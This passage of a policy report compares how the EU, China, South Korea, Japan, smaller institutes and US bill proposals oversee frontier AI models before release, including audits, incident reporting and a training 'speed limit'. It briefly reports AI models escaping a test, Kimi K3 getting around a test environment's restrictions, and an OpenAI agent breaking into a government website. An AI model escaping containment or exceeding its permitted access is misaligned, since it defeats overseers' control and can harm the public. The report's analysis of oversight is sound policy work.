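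The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of such testing refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so it does not seem to include an agent's escape onto the internet. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) had summarised the new powers in August as including evaluation before release, which is the Commission's position more than settled law.

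The rules for AI systems can also apply to a system that is never sold, because a company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the EU. If employees in a Dublin office used an internal coding agent, the AI Office might be able to inspect it under its new powers. But the duties on systems concern banned practices, transparency and, from 2027, high-risk uses, so an inspector would have no obvious reason to ask whether the agent was deceiving its overseers.

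The Act's text better supports the companies' position on models that stay inside an American laboratory, and the Commission's position on the history of models it finds on the European market. Only the Court of Justice can decide the cases in between, and only if a company challenges a decision. A developer with a large European business may prefer to answer questions even about testing it believes the Act does not cover, so the Commission can learn a good deal without establishing that the Act applies.

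EU legislators could have revised the exclusion for research and testing in 2026, but the July regulation left it unchanged while rewriting two paragraphs of Article 2 and adding another. The Parliament voted on the text on 16 June, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test.

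## China's registration of public AI services

China's main AI rules, like the EU's, apply to supplying the public, but they exclude development and internal use much more clearly. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the safety of many public AI services and file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This process is compulsory, unlike the American reviews before release, but the tests mostly cover banned content.

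### Who has to file

Seven government bodies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English through AGORA. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The measures don't define that phrase. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people almost certainly qualifies, while a tool that drafts invoices for accountants might not.

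An earlier, stricter draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Algorithm filing is older than chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, traces it to 2022 rules on the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps and online shops.

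The CAC describes two routes for public AI services in its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company that offers its own model files the model nationally. If a company's app only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company registers the app with the local cyberspace office. A travel agency that built a booking assistant on Alibaba's filed model, for example, would need only the local registration.

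Companies start both procedures at their local office, and the national CAC completes the filings. Neither the measures nor the notice specifies what each level checks, how long a review may take, or how a company could appeal a refusal. A filing is not formally a licence, since the measures cover permits in a separate article. But an app that is already online must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so users and officials can easily spot a service without a number.

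The measures leave most penalties to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set none, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, then suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. In practice, a company that can't complete its filing has to stay out of the public Chinese market. The measures don't authorize officials to stop it from training the model further or using it internally.

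China treats AI services offered from abroad differently. If one breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it by technical means. Blocking keeps the service away from Chinese users but gives officials no information about the model. The filing system does not help with foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that these two models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

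### The security assessment

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation. The GB/T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

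The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks the data again after collection, then filters all of it. Assessors later check a sample of at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

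The company then writes banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The standard sets these minimums for testing the model:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

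The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and a model that refused 16 of 300 would fail.

People and software each run the main safety test, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable each time. If reviewers find 80 unacceptable answers among 1,000, the model passes their test with 92%. The 90% threshold applies to the model's own output, before any further processing. Providers must also screen what users type in.

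The pass mark applies to the average across 31 types of risk, and the standard sets no minimum for each type. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism, the fewest allowed. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points, so it could still pass. The company also writes its own questions and can make them easy, although officials may use the standard to run their own tests.

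CSET questions how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often. The standard calls for a new safety assessment after every important update, but the company conducts that assessment itself. The number of filings also limits how closely officials can examine each one. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, or more than two a day.

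### Mostly a test of content

Eight of the standard's 31 risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

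None of the categories is about helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. A tester could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws". But the test would show only whether the model answers, so a model that could give instructions for making nerve gas would pass if it refused. The standard doesn't require tests with the safeguards off, which British and American testers run.

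The tests cover even less of what an agent does. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. A tester could check for all 31 risks without finding that ability, because the questions ask the model to produce content and don't place it in a restricted environment.

The standard has some rules for development. A company should measure the safety of the model's output during training, audit its code, check the model for hidden backdoors, and keep training systems separate from those that serve customers. Assessors can ask for the training records to see how a company built the model, but only when the company wants to offer a service.

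Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" to its principles. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it also gave guidance for each stage of a model's life, including a way to return to an earlier version during research and development. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) lists a third version among the news of September 2026. However, these frameworks are advisory, and a company can complete a filing without showing that it follows them.

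### Models that never reach the public

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The exemption covers use as well as research, so a company that uses a model only for its own work is outside the system, whether the model writes billing software or trains its successor. Lawyers dispute much of this under the EU's AI Act.

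The measures probably do not apply to unreleased models, because they are limited to the use of AI to provide services to the public. The exemption in the same article covers organisations rather than models. Read literally, it would not cover a model that Alibaba, for example, is still training, because Alibaba already serves the public.

In China, the company that uses its model internally from January to September would have to file in time for the launch, and might approach its local office in the summer. Once the service was running, officials could inspect it under Article 19 and require the company to explain where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, so they could ask about decisions made the year before. The measures would give them no clear right to ask about the model's successor, or about what the first model did inside the company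 in the spring.

The measures are less clear about open-weight models, which many leading Chinese developers publish. They cover services offered through "programmable interfaces and other means" but do not mention publishing model parameters. A laboratory that published a model without running a chatbot could argue that it was providing a technology, not a service. But most large developers publish models and run chatbots, so they have to file anyway.

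### New rules and a promised law

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The register is growing quickly, but it counts services, only a few of which can involve frontier models.

Most recent changes to registration add new kinds of service. Rules on AI that imitates a human companion took effect in July, and the first such service appears in the CAC's figures for September and October. These rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Companies also have to file models that run on a phone. The first phase of a CAC enforcement campaign against misuse of AI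 dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

Guidelines on AI agents, issued in May, are closer to this field's concerns. They recommend that developers get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. A standards body has also published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. If the filing required tests for those threats, the system would cover much more of what the foreign institutes look for, though still only for public services.

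China has no general AI law. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, promised on 3 November to speed up work on one, according to the business news site Caixin (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Phoenix (凤凰网) reports that the agency wants safety standards for the whole life of a model and wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for trying new products under lighter rules.

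A duty to disclose incidents during training would go well beyond the 2023 measures. It is too early to say whether the law will contain one, because the agency described the law's aims but not its text. Several groups of legal scholars have written model laws, but these are proposals.

No announcement in 2026 seems to have created a national body to monitor frontier models. The closest came in September, when Chen, the state security minister, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). China and the United States also agreed that month to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government can use it to report an incident in China only if it knows about the incident, which is a good practical reason to require companies to report them.

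### The safety association and the laboratories

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, is the body that most resembles a Chinese AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as apparently the government's equivalent of the institutes in other countries, whose network had left China out. CnAISDA's Chinese name means "research network", which is more accurate than its English name because the body brings together experts from existing institutions.

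Those experts took much of the initiative, as the title of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association has leading experts but faces obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. Much of its visible work is diplomatic. In July 2026, for example, it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on evaluating frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy as co-host (Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)).

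Some state-backed laboratories test models themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of leading models in July 2025 that covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, none of which the filing tests cover. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, which helped draft the national standard, began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026 and invited others to join, according to ITBear科技资讯's *国家工业信息安全中心启动大模型安全测评基准建设 邀各方共建全维度评测体系* (2026).

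The interim measures make government departments, such as those for internet information, industry and public security, responsible for supervision. They give no role to the association or the laboratories, which have no known power to demand a model or delay a release. If a laboratory found that a model was dangerously good at designing pathogens, it could publish the result or warn a ministry. The CAC could then examine the public service, but the measures set no limit on a model's ability to design pathogens.

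### What officials may learn informally

Chinese officials could know much more about unreleased models than the filing rules suggest. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that needs the CAC's cooperation for every launch has good reason to answer an official's questions. An official could probably find out what DeepSeek was training by asking the company.

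There is plenty of evidence of contact between officials and AI companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Baidu helped draft the national standard with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency team. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a standards meeting in May. An official from the industry ministry attended a February meeting of the main AI industry alliance, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

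This is weak evidence of monitoring, though. Companies everywhere help write standards and meet officials at conferences, and neither activity shows that an official examined a checkpoint or read a log of internal use. The lack of public reports is also weak evidence against monitoring, because neither companies nor officials would have much reason to announce such access. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates, although Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

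## South Korea, Japan and other national institutes

South Korea has written its AI safety institute into law and lets a ministry investigate companies that develop the largest models. Japan relies on guidance, and companies there can refuse government requests without penalty. There is no public record of either country testing a leading American model before release.

### Which models the Korean law covers

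South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into three tracks: transparency for AI-generated content, duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, and safety requirements for frontier models. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the safety requirements a world first. South Korea may be the first single country with such requirements, but the EU's rules for frontier models had already applied for five months.

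A presidential decree sets out which systems must meet the safety requirements. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) explains that a system must meet all three of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, falls well short of the threshold. No Korean model reached it when Park (2026) examined it in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Park cites estimates of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The safety requirements therefore applied at first only to foreign companies.

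Those companies could use the other two conditions to argue that the duties don't apply to them. In Korea, a company could acknowledge using 5 × 10^26 operations but deny that its model threatens anyone's life or rights. In the EU, crossing the compute threshold is normally enough to trigger the heavier duties.

### Duties, inspections and fines

A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. A draft notice published with the decree added time limits for reporting, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

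DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the minister can inspect a company and order it to correct a violation or suspend the activity. California's emergency office has neither power. Foreign companies above a certain size, such as those with a million Korean users, must also appoint a representative in the country to whom officials can send questions.

The maximum fine, however, is only 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. Article 43 of the Act allows fines for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, or ignoring an order to correct or suspend. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it ignores an order. A suspension order would hurt a company more than the fine because it could lose its Korean customers, and few companies would openly defy the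 ministry in a market they want to keep.

The ministry has also promised a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, which runs until about 22 January 2027. Until then, Park reports, it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. The ministry does not seem to have investigated any frontier developer under the Act so far. Korean regulators can be tougher under other laws. In February 2025, for example, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns about personal data.

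Most companies have asked the ministry about other parts of the Act. Its support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). This is unsurprising, because thousands of Korean companies may have to label AI-generated content, while only a handful of foreign companies train models above the threshold.

### Does the Korean duty begin before release?

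The Act's wording on this is in some ways stronger than the EU's. It requires companies to manage risks over the "entire AI lifecycle", and ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* points out that it does not exempt scientific research or testing before a product reaches the market. The EU's AI Act does have those exemptions, and companies rely on them when they argue that it does not cover unreleased models.

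But the Korean duty falls only on "AI business operators", and Park explains that a developer is one if it develops AI *and provides it*. A company that has never provided AI to anyone could say it isn't an operator yet. In its guidelines, the ministry also interprets the category of businesses that use AI as excluding those that use it internally to develop their own products.

A company might finish a model in January, use it internally and start selling it in September. If the model is the company's first product, the ministry would have trouble demanding anything in May, when the model is still only used internally. In September, the ministry could ask how the company had assessed the model's risks during training, because the duty covers the whole lifecycle.

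The ministry would have a better case in May if the company already sold an older model in Korea, because the company would then be an operator. The Act applies the safety duty to any system above the threshold and contains no explicit requirement that customers have access to it. On that reading, Korea could ask OpenAI about a model that only OpenAI's staff had used.

According to Baker Botts, the Act applies to conduct abroad when it affects the Korean market. A foreign company could reasonably argue that a model used only inside its San Francisco office hardly affects that market. No court seems to have ruled on any of this. The US Commerce Department's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess their compliance before launch and treats entry to the Korean market as the key moment. Most companies will probably do the same.

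### What the Korean institute can do

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before its AI Basic Act passed, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Article 12 of the Act, as published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), is devoted to the institute. A later government would therefore find it harder to abolish than Britain's AISI or America's CAISI, which were not established by statute.

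Article 40 gives the minister the power to investigate. The statute secures the institute's existence but gives it no right of access to models. The institute mainly studies risks and evaluation methods, and the ministry assigned it to prepare the guideline on how developers should meet the safety duty. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urged the government to amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use.

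Like its British and American counterparts, the institute depends on agreements for access. It signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June 2026 to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI and on high-risk fields (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). There is no public sign that OpenAI has given it an unreleased model.

Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from the opposition legislator Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Kim's bill would come closer to a mandate to monitor frontier models than anything now in the Act,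 especially if officials could designate a model below the compute threshold. Park also wants the threshold reconsidered, because it leaves out inference.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's government says in an official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, that it aims to be "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". In line with that aim, its AI promotion law, fully in force since 1 September 2025, contains no compute threshold, required tests or fines. Most of its 28 articles cover research, education, shared computers and planning.

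Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) gives the government three ways to approach a company. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 16 directs the government to collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, can ask anyone for help when it finds this "particularly necessary".

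If a company in Tokyo trained a model with worrying hacking abilities and refused to give the headquarters its test results, the headquarters could repeat the request, and the government could send formal advice. The government could also make information about the case public, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* mentions. Under this law, it could not fine the company, search its offices or stop it from releasing the model. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes companies' responsibilities as non-binding for this reason.

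Publicity may work better in Japan than it sounds. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal guidance. A domestic company that depends on officials for subsidies and permits would be reluctant to appear uncooperative, while an American developer with a small Tokyo office has less to lose by appearing so.

Japan's duty to cooperate begins earlier than almost any other. Article 7 applies to anyone who "intends to develop or provide" products that use AI, so a company has to cooperate even before it has trained anything. The Act also calls for transparency in research and development. The government could therefore cite the Act when asking about checkpoints or internal use, without first having to argue that it applied, but the company could still refuse.

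In the government's best-known use of persuasion so far, the Cabinet Office asked X in January 2026 to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. The inquiry was into a frontier developer, but it concerned a product already on the market and harm that users could see for themselves.

### The Japanese institute

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body overseen by the economy ministry. The 2025 law does not mention the institute. The institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says that Japan promotes AI safety mainly through soft law, meaning voluntary guidelines, though officials are considering where regulation may be needed.

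The institute has contributed two such guidelines, one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and one on red-teaming. They could help a Japanese company that has never red-teamed its own chatbot. In October 2025, the institute signed an agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on evaluation methods, but it has not announced a test of an unreleased frontier model.

Japan has had more influence through the G7, which began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and a questionnaire on how they follow it. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had filled in the questionnaire, and the OECD had published their answers. Officials in any country can read what a company says about its safety practices but can't check it, and a company with something to hide can decline to take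 part.

### Five smaller institutes

The other institutes resemble Japan's more than Korea's. Governments set them up by announcement, usually inside an existing agency or university, and none of the five in the table can make a company do anything.

| Institute | Founded | Parent ministry | Legal basis | Compulsory powers | Frontier model tested before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | No statute | None | None known |
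| Singapore | 2024 | Digital Development and Information | No statute | None | None known |
| India | 2025 | Electronics and Information Technology | No statute | None | None known |
| France (INESIA) | 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No statute | None | None known |
| Australia | Announced 2025, opened 2026 | Industry, Science and Resources | No statute | None | None known |

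"None known" is a weaker claim than "none", because a company may share a model in confidence. But an institute that had tested an important model early would have good reason to mention it when asking for next year's budget.

Three of the five institutes are networks. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, India divides the work among universities and other partners, and France's institute coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, without being a separate legal entity. This is an inexpensive way to gather expertise, but a company with an unreleased model to share may have to trust several organisations with it.

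France's institute has less need for its own powers than the other institutes do, because the EU's AI Office can already demand information about models sold in France.

Australia is the most likely to move out of this group. ZDNet Korea reports that in November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a law requiring frontier developers that want to do business in the country to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents. A new regulator would oversee them. In September, OpenAI had told the government that one of its agents had broken into a government website, and ministers thought the company had disclosed too little. The government has not yet decided which models the law would cover or when it would start, so it is unclear whether the evaluations would come before release.

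### The international network

Ten governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare testing methods, run joint exercises and try to agree on how to interpret the results, but the network doesn't inspect companies or approve models.

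In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States and Britain had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, so the old name no longer suited two of the most important members. The new name describes the work more accurately, since measurement is most of what the members do together.

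In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, for example, institutes from nine members tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, held up in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking attempts. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked its grades.

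The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and the difference varied by subject. The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages, so the testers still needed human reviewers. Korean officials who relied on British test results in English might overestimate how safe a model is for their own citizens. No institute could easily have covered ten languages alone.

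The choice of models also shows the network's limits. Anyone could download Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so members could test them without a company's permission. A later exercise on AI agents included some closed models, but its main purpose was to learn how to run such tests rather than to evaluate an unreleased product.

Membership does not seem to give a country access to models that it could not get alone. Each institute negotiates with each company separately, and members are not obliged to share unreleased models with each other. A company that gives CAISI a version without safeguards would be alarmed if ten governments ended up with it. Britain is the coordinator, but the White House's 17-day hold on new American models still applied to it.

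Membership in the network may indirectly help an institute reach agreements with developers, because an institute that has learned to run a proper evaluation has more to offer them. South Korea and Japan obtained their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after joining, but it is hard to tell whether the network had much to do with that, because both companies were also expanding their business in the two countries.

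South Korea's government doesn't want to depend on such goodwill. Ha Jung-woo, the vice chairman of its presidential AI council, said in August that American export controls on frontier models could return at any time, and that unequal access to the models could create gaps in national capabilities. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha wants Korea to keep the ability to build such models itself. A domestic frontier model would give the Korean ministry a developer that its inspectors could easily reach, but Ha acknowledged that the national project to build one needs to be reviewed to determine whether it can still catch up.

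## US proposals to extend oversight to development

Congress could oversee development at frontier AI companies more easily than most legislatures could, because most of the leading companies are based in the United States. But since Trump revoked the duty to report training runs, federal officials have had no legal right to learn what a company is training or how it uses a model internally. A House bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report on internal use and let the government suspend their work. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed stricter rules. Some private evaluators already have the kind of access both proposals would require, but only because companies gave it voluntarily.

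### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, to write the rules, receive companies' reports and license auditors. The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the bill from one part of their Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

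| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents, publish a report with each release |
| Large | Also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register, publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, send summaries of risks from internal use |
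| Very large | Also have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed auditor continuing access |

The bill requires summaries of internal use similar to California's, but it closes two gaps in California's rules. A company would need the Under Secretary's agreement to report less often than every three months. The company would also have to summarise "an assessment" of the risks, rather than "any assessment" as in California, so it could not avoid the duty by never making one.

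The bill improves more on California's rules for reporting incidents. Companies would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. A company would therefore have to report it if a frontier model escaped during training and caused $20 million in damage.

The licensed auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have the most access. A very large developer must give its auditor unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request. At least every six months, the auditor reports on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. If a model develops an ability that undermines an earlier finding, the auditor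 has seven days to report again. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and read the evidence behind a report.

In the earlier example of a model finished in January and sold in September, an auditor could have interviewed the engineers, read the logs of what the model did and sent Commerce a report by June. Officials would still not test the model themselves, because only the auditor would have access, but they would know far more than they do now.

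Under the standard for these audits, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who believed that a model would cure several cancers might therefore have to accept a fairly large chance that it would also help someone start a pandemic.

### A power to suspend training

Under section 8 of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

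If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the company could ask for a hearing until 11 March, and the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. A final order issued that day would last until 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Without a final order, the provisional one would lapse on 15 April. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims, so a company could lose about six weeks of training before a judge looked at the case. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

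Section 8 would also bar the executive branch, including the president, from restricting a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Anthropic could have cited such a rule in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against its models, though the department could have given a different reason for the controls.

The bill is less clear about how early in training the Secretary's power begins. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 90 days passes that threshold after 30 days, so a company could argue that the Secretary has no power over the first month. But the bill also counts a company that has only "initiated the training" of such a model as a frontier developer, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover the whole run.

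A bigger gap is that a laboratory with no revenue stays in the lowest tier no matter how much it spends. It would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not have to submit summaries of internal use or have an auditor. Few companies build a very capable model and sell nothing, but outsiders would know less about such a company than about any other.

### Progress in Congress

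The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, also wanted to add rules on containing models. The bill does not seem to have left committee since, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

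A new Congress could pass the same text, but states would have good reason to object because the bill bars them from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

The bill sets no start date for its ban on state rules, so the ban would apparently take effect at once, while the federal duties would begin later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to open its reporting channels, and companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, companies might not have to send summaries of internal use to anyone. Congress could fix this by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin.

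### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments** each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- **Testing and audits** by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block internal training as well as releases
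- **Embedded evaluators** who work inside the company with the access of an employee
- **A speed limit** on using a new model to improve the next one
- **Capability thresholds** that a company may not pass, in training or deployment, without matching progress in safety and security

The power to block training in Amodei's plan seems broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act. The Act would require the Commerce Secretary to find that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas a failed test might be enough under Amodei's plan.

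The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models at an increasing pace. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to help improve its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would end on 14 February in this example. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He calls these measures experiments, so the company could drop them.

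Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for a government to act.

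Either wait would be hard to enforce from outside the company. An official couldn't tell from a quarterly summary whether a model had rewritten training code for a safety experiment or for the next product. Someone would have to read the logs, so enforcing the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators. The law would also have to define when training ends, or a company could have a late checkpoint work on the successor before the waiting period began.

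Amodei and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors disagree about state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also says complying with such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

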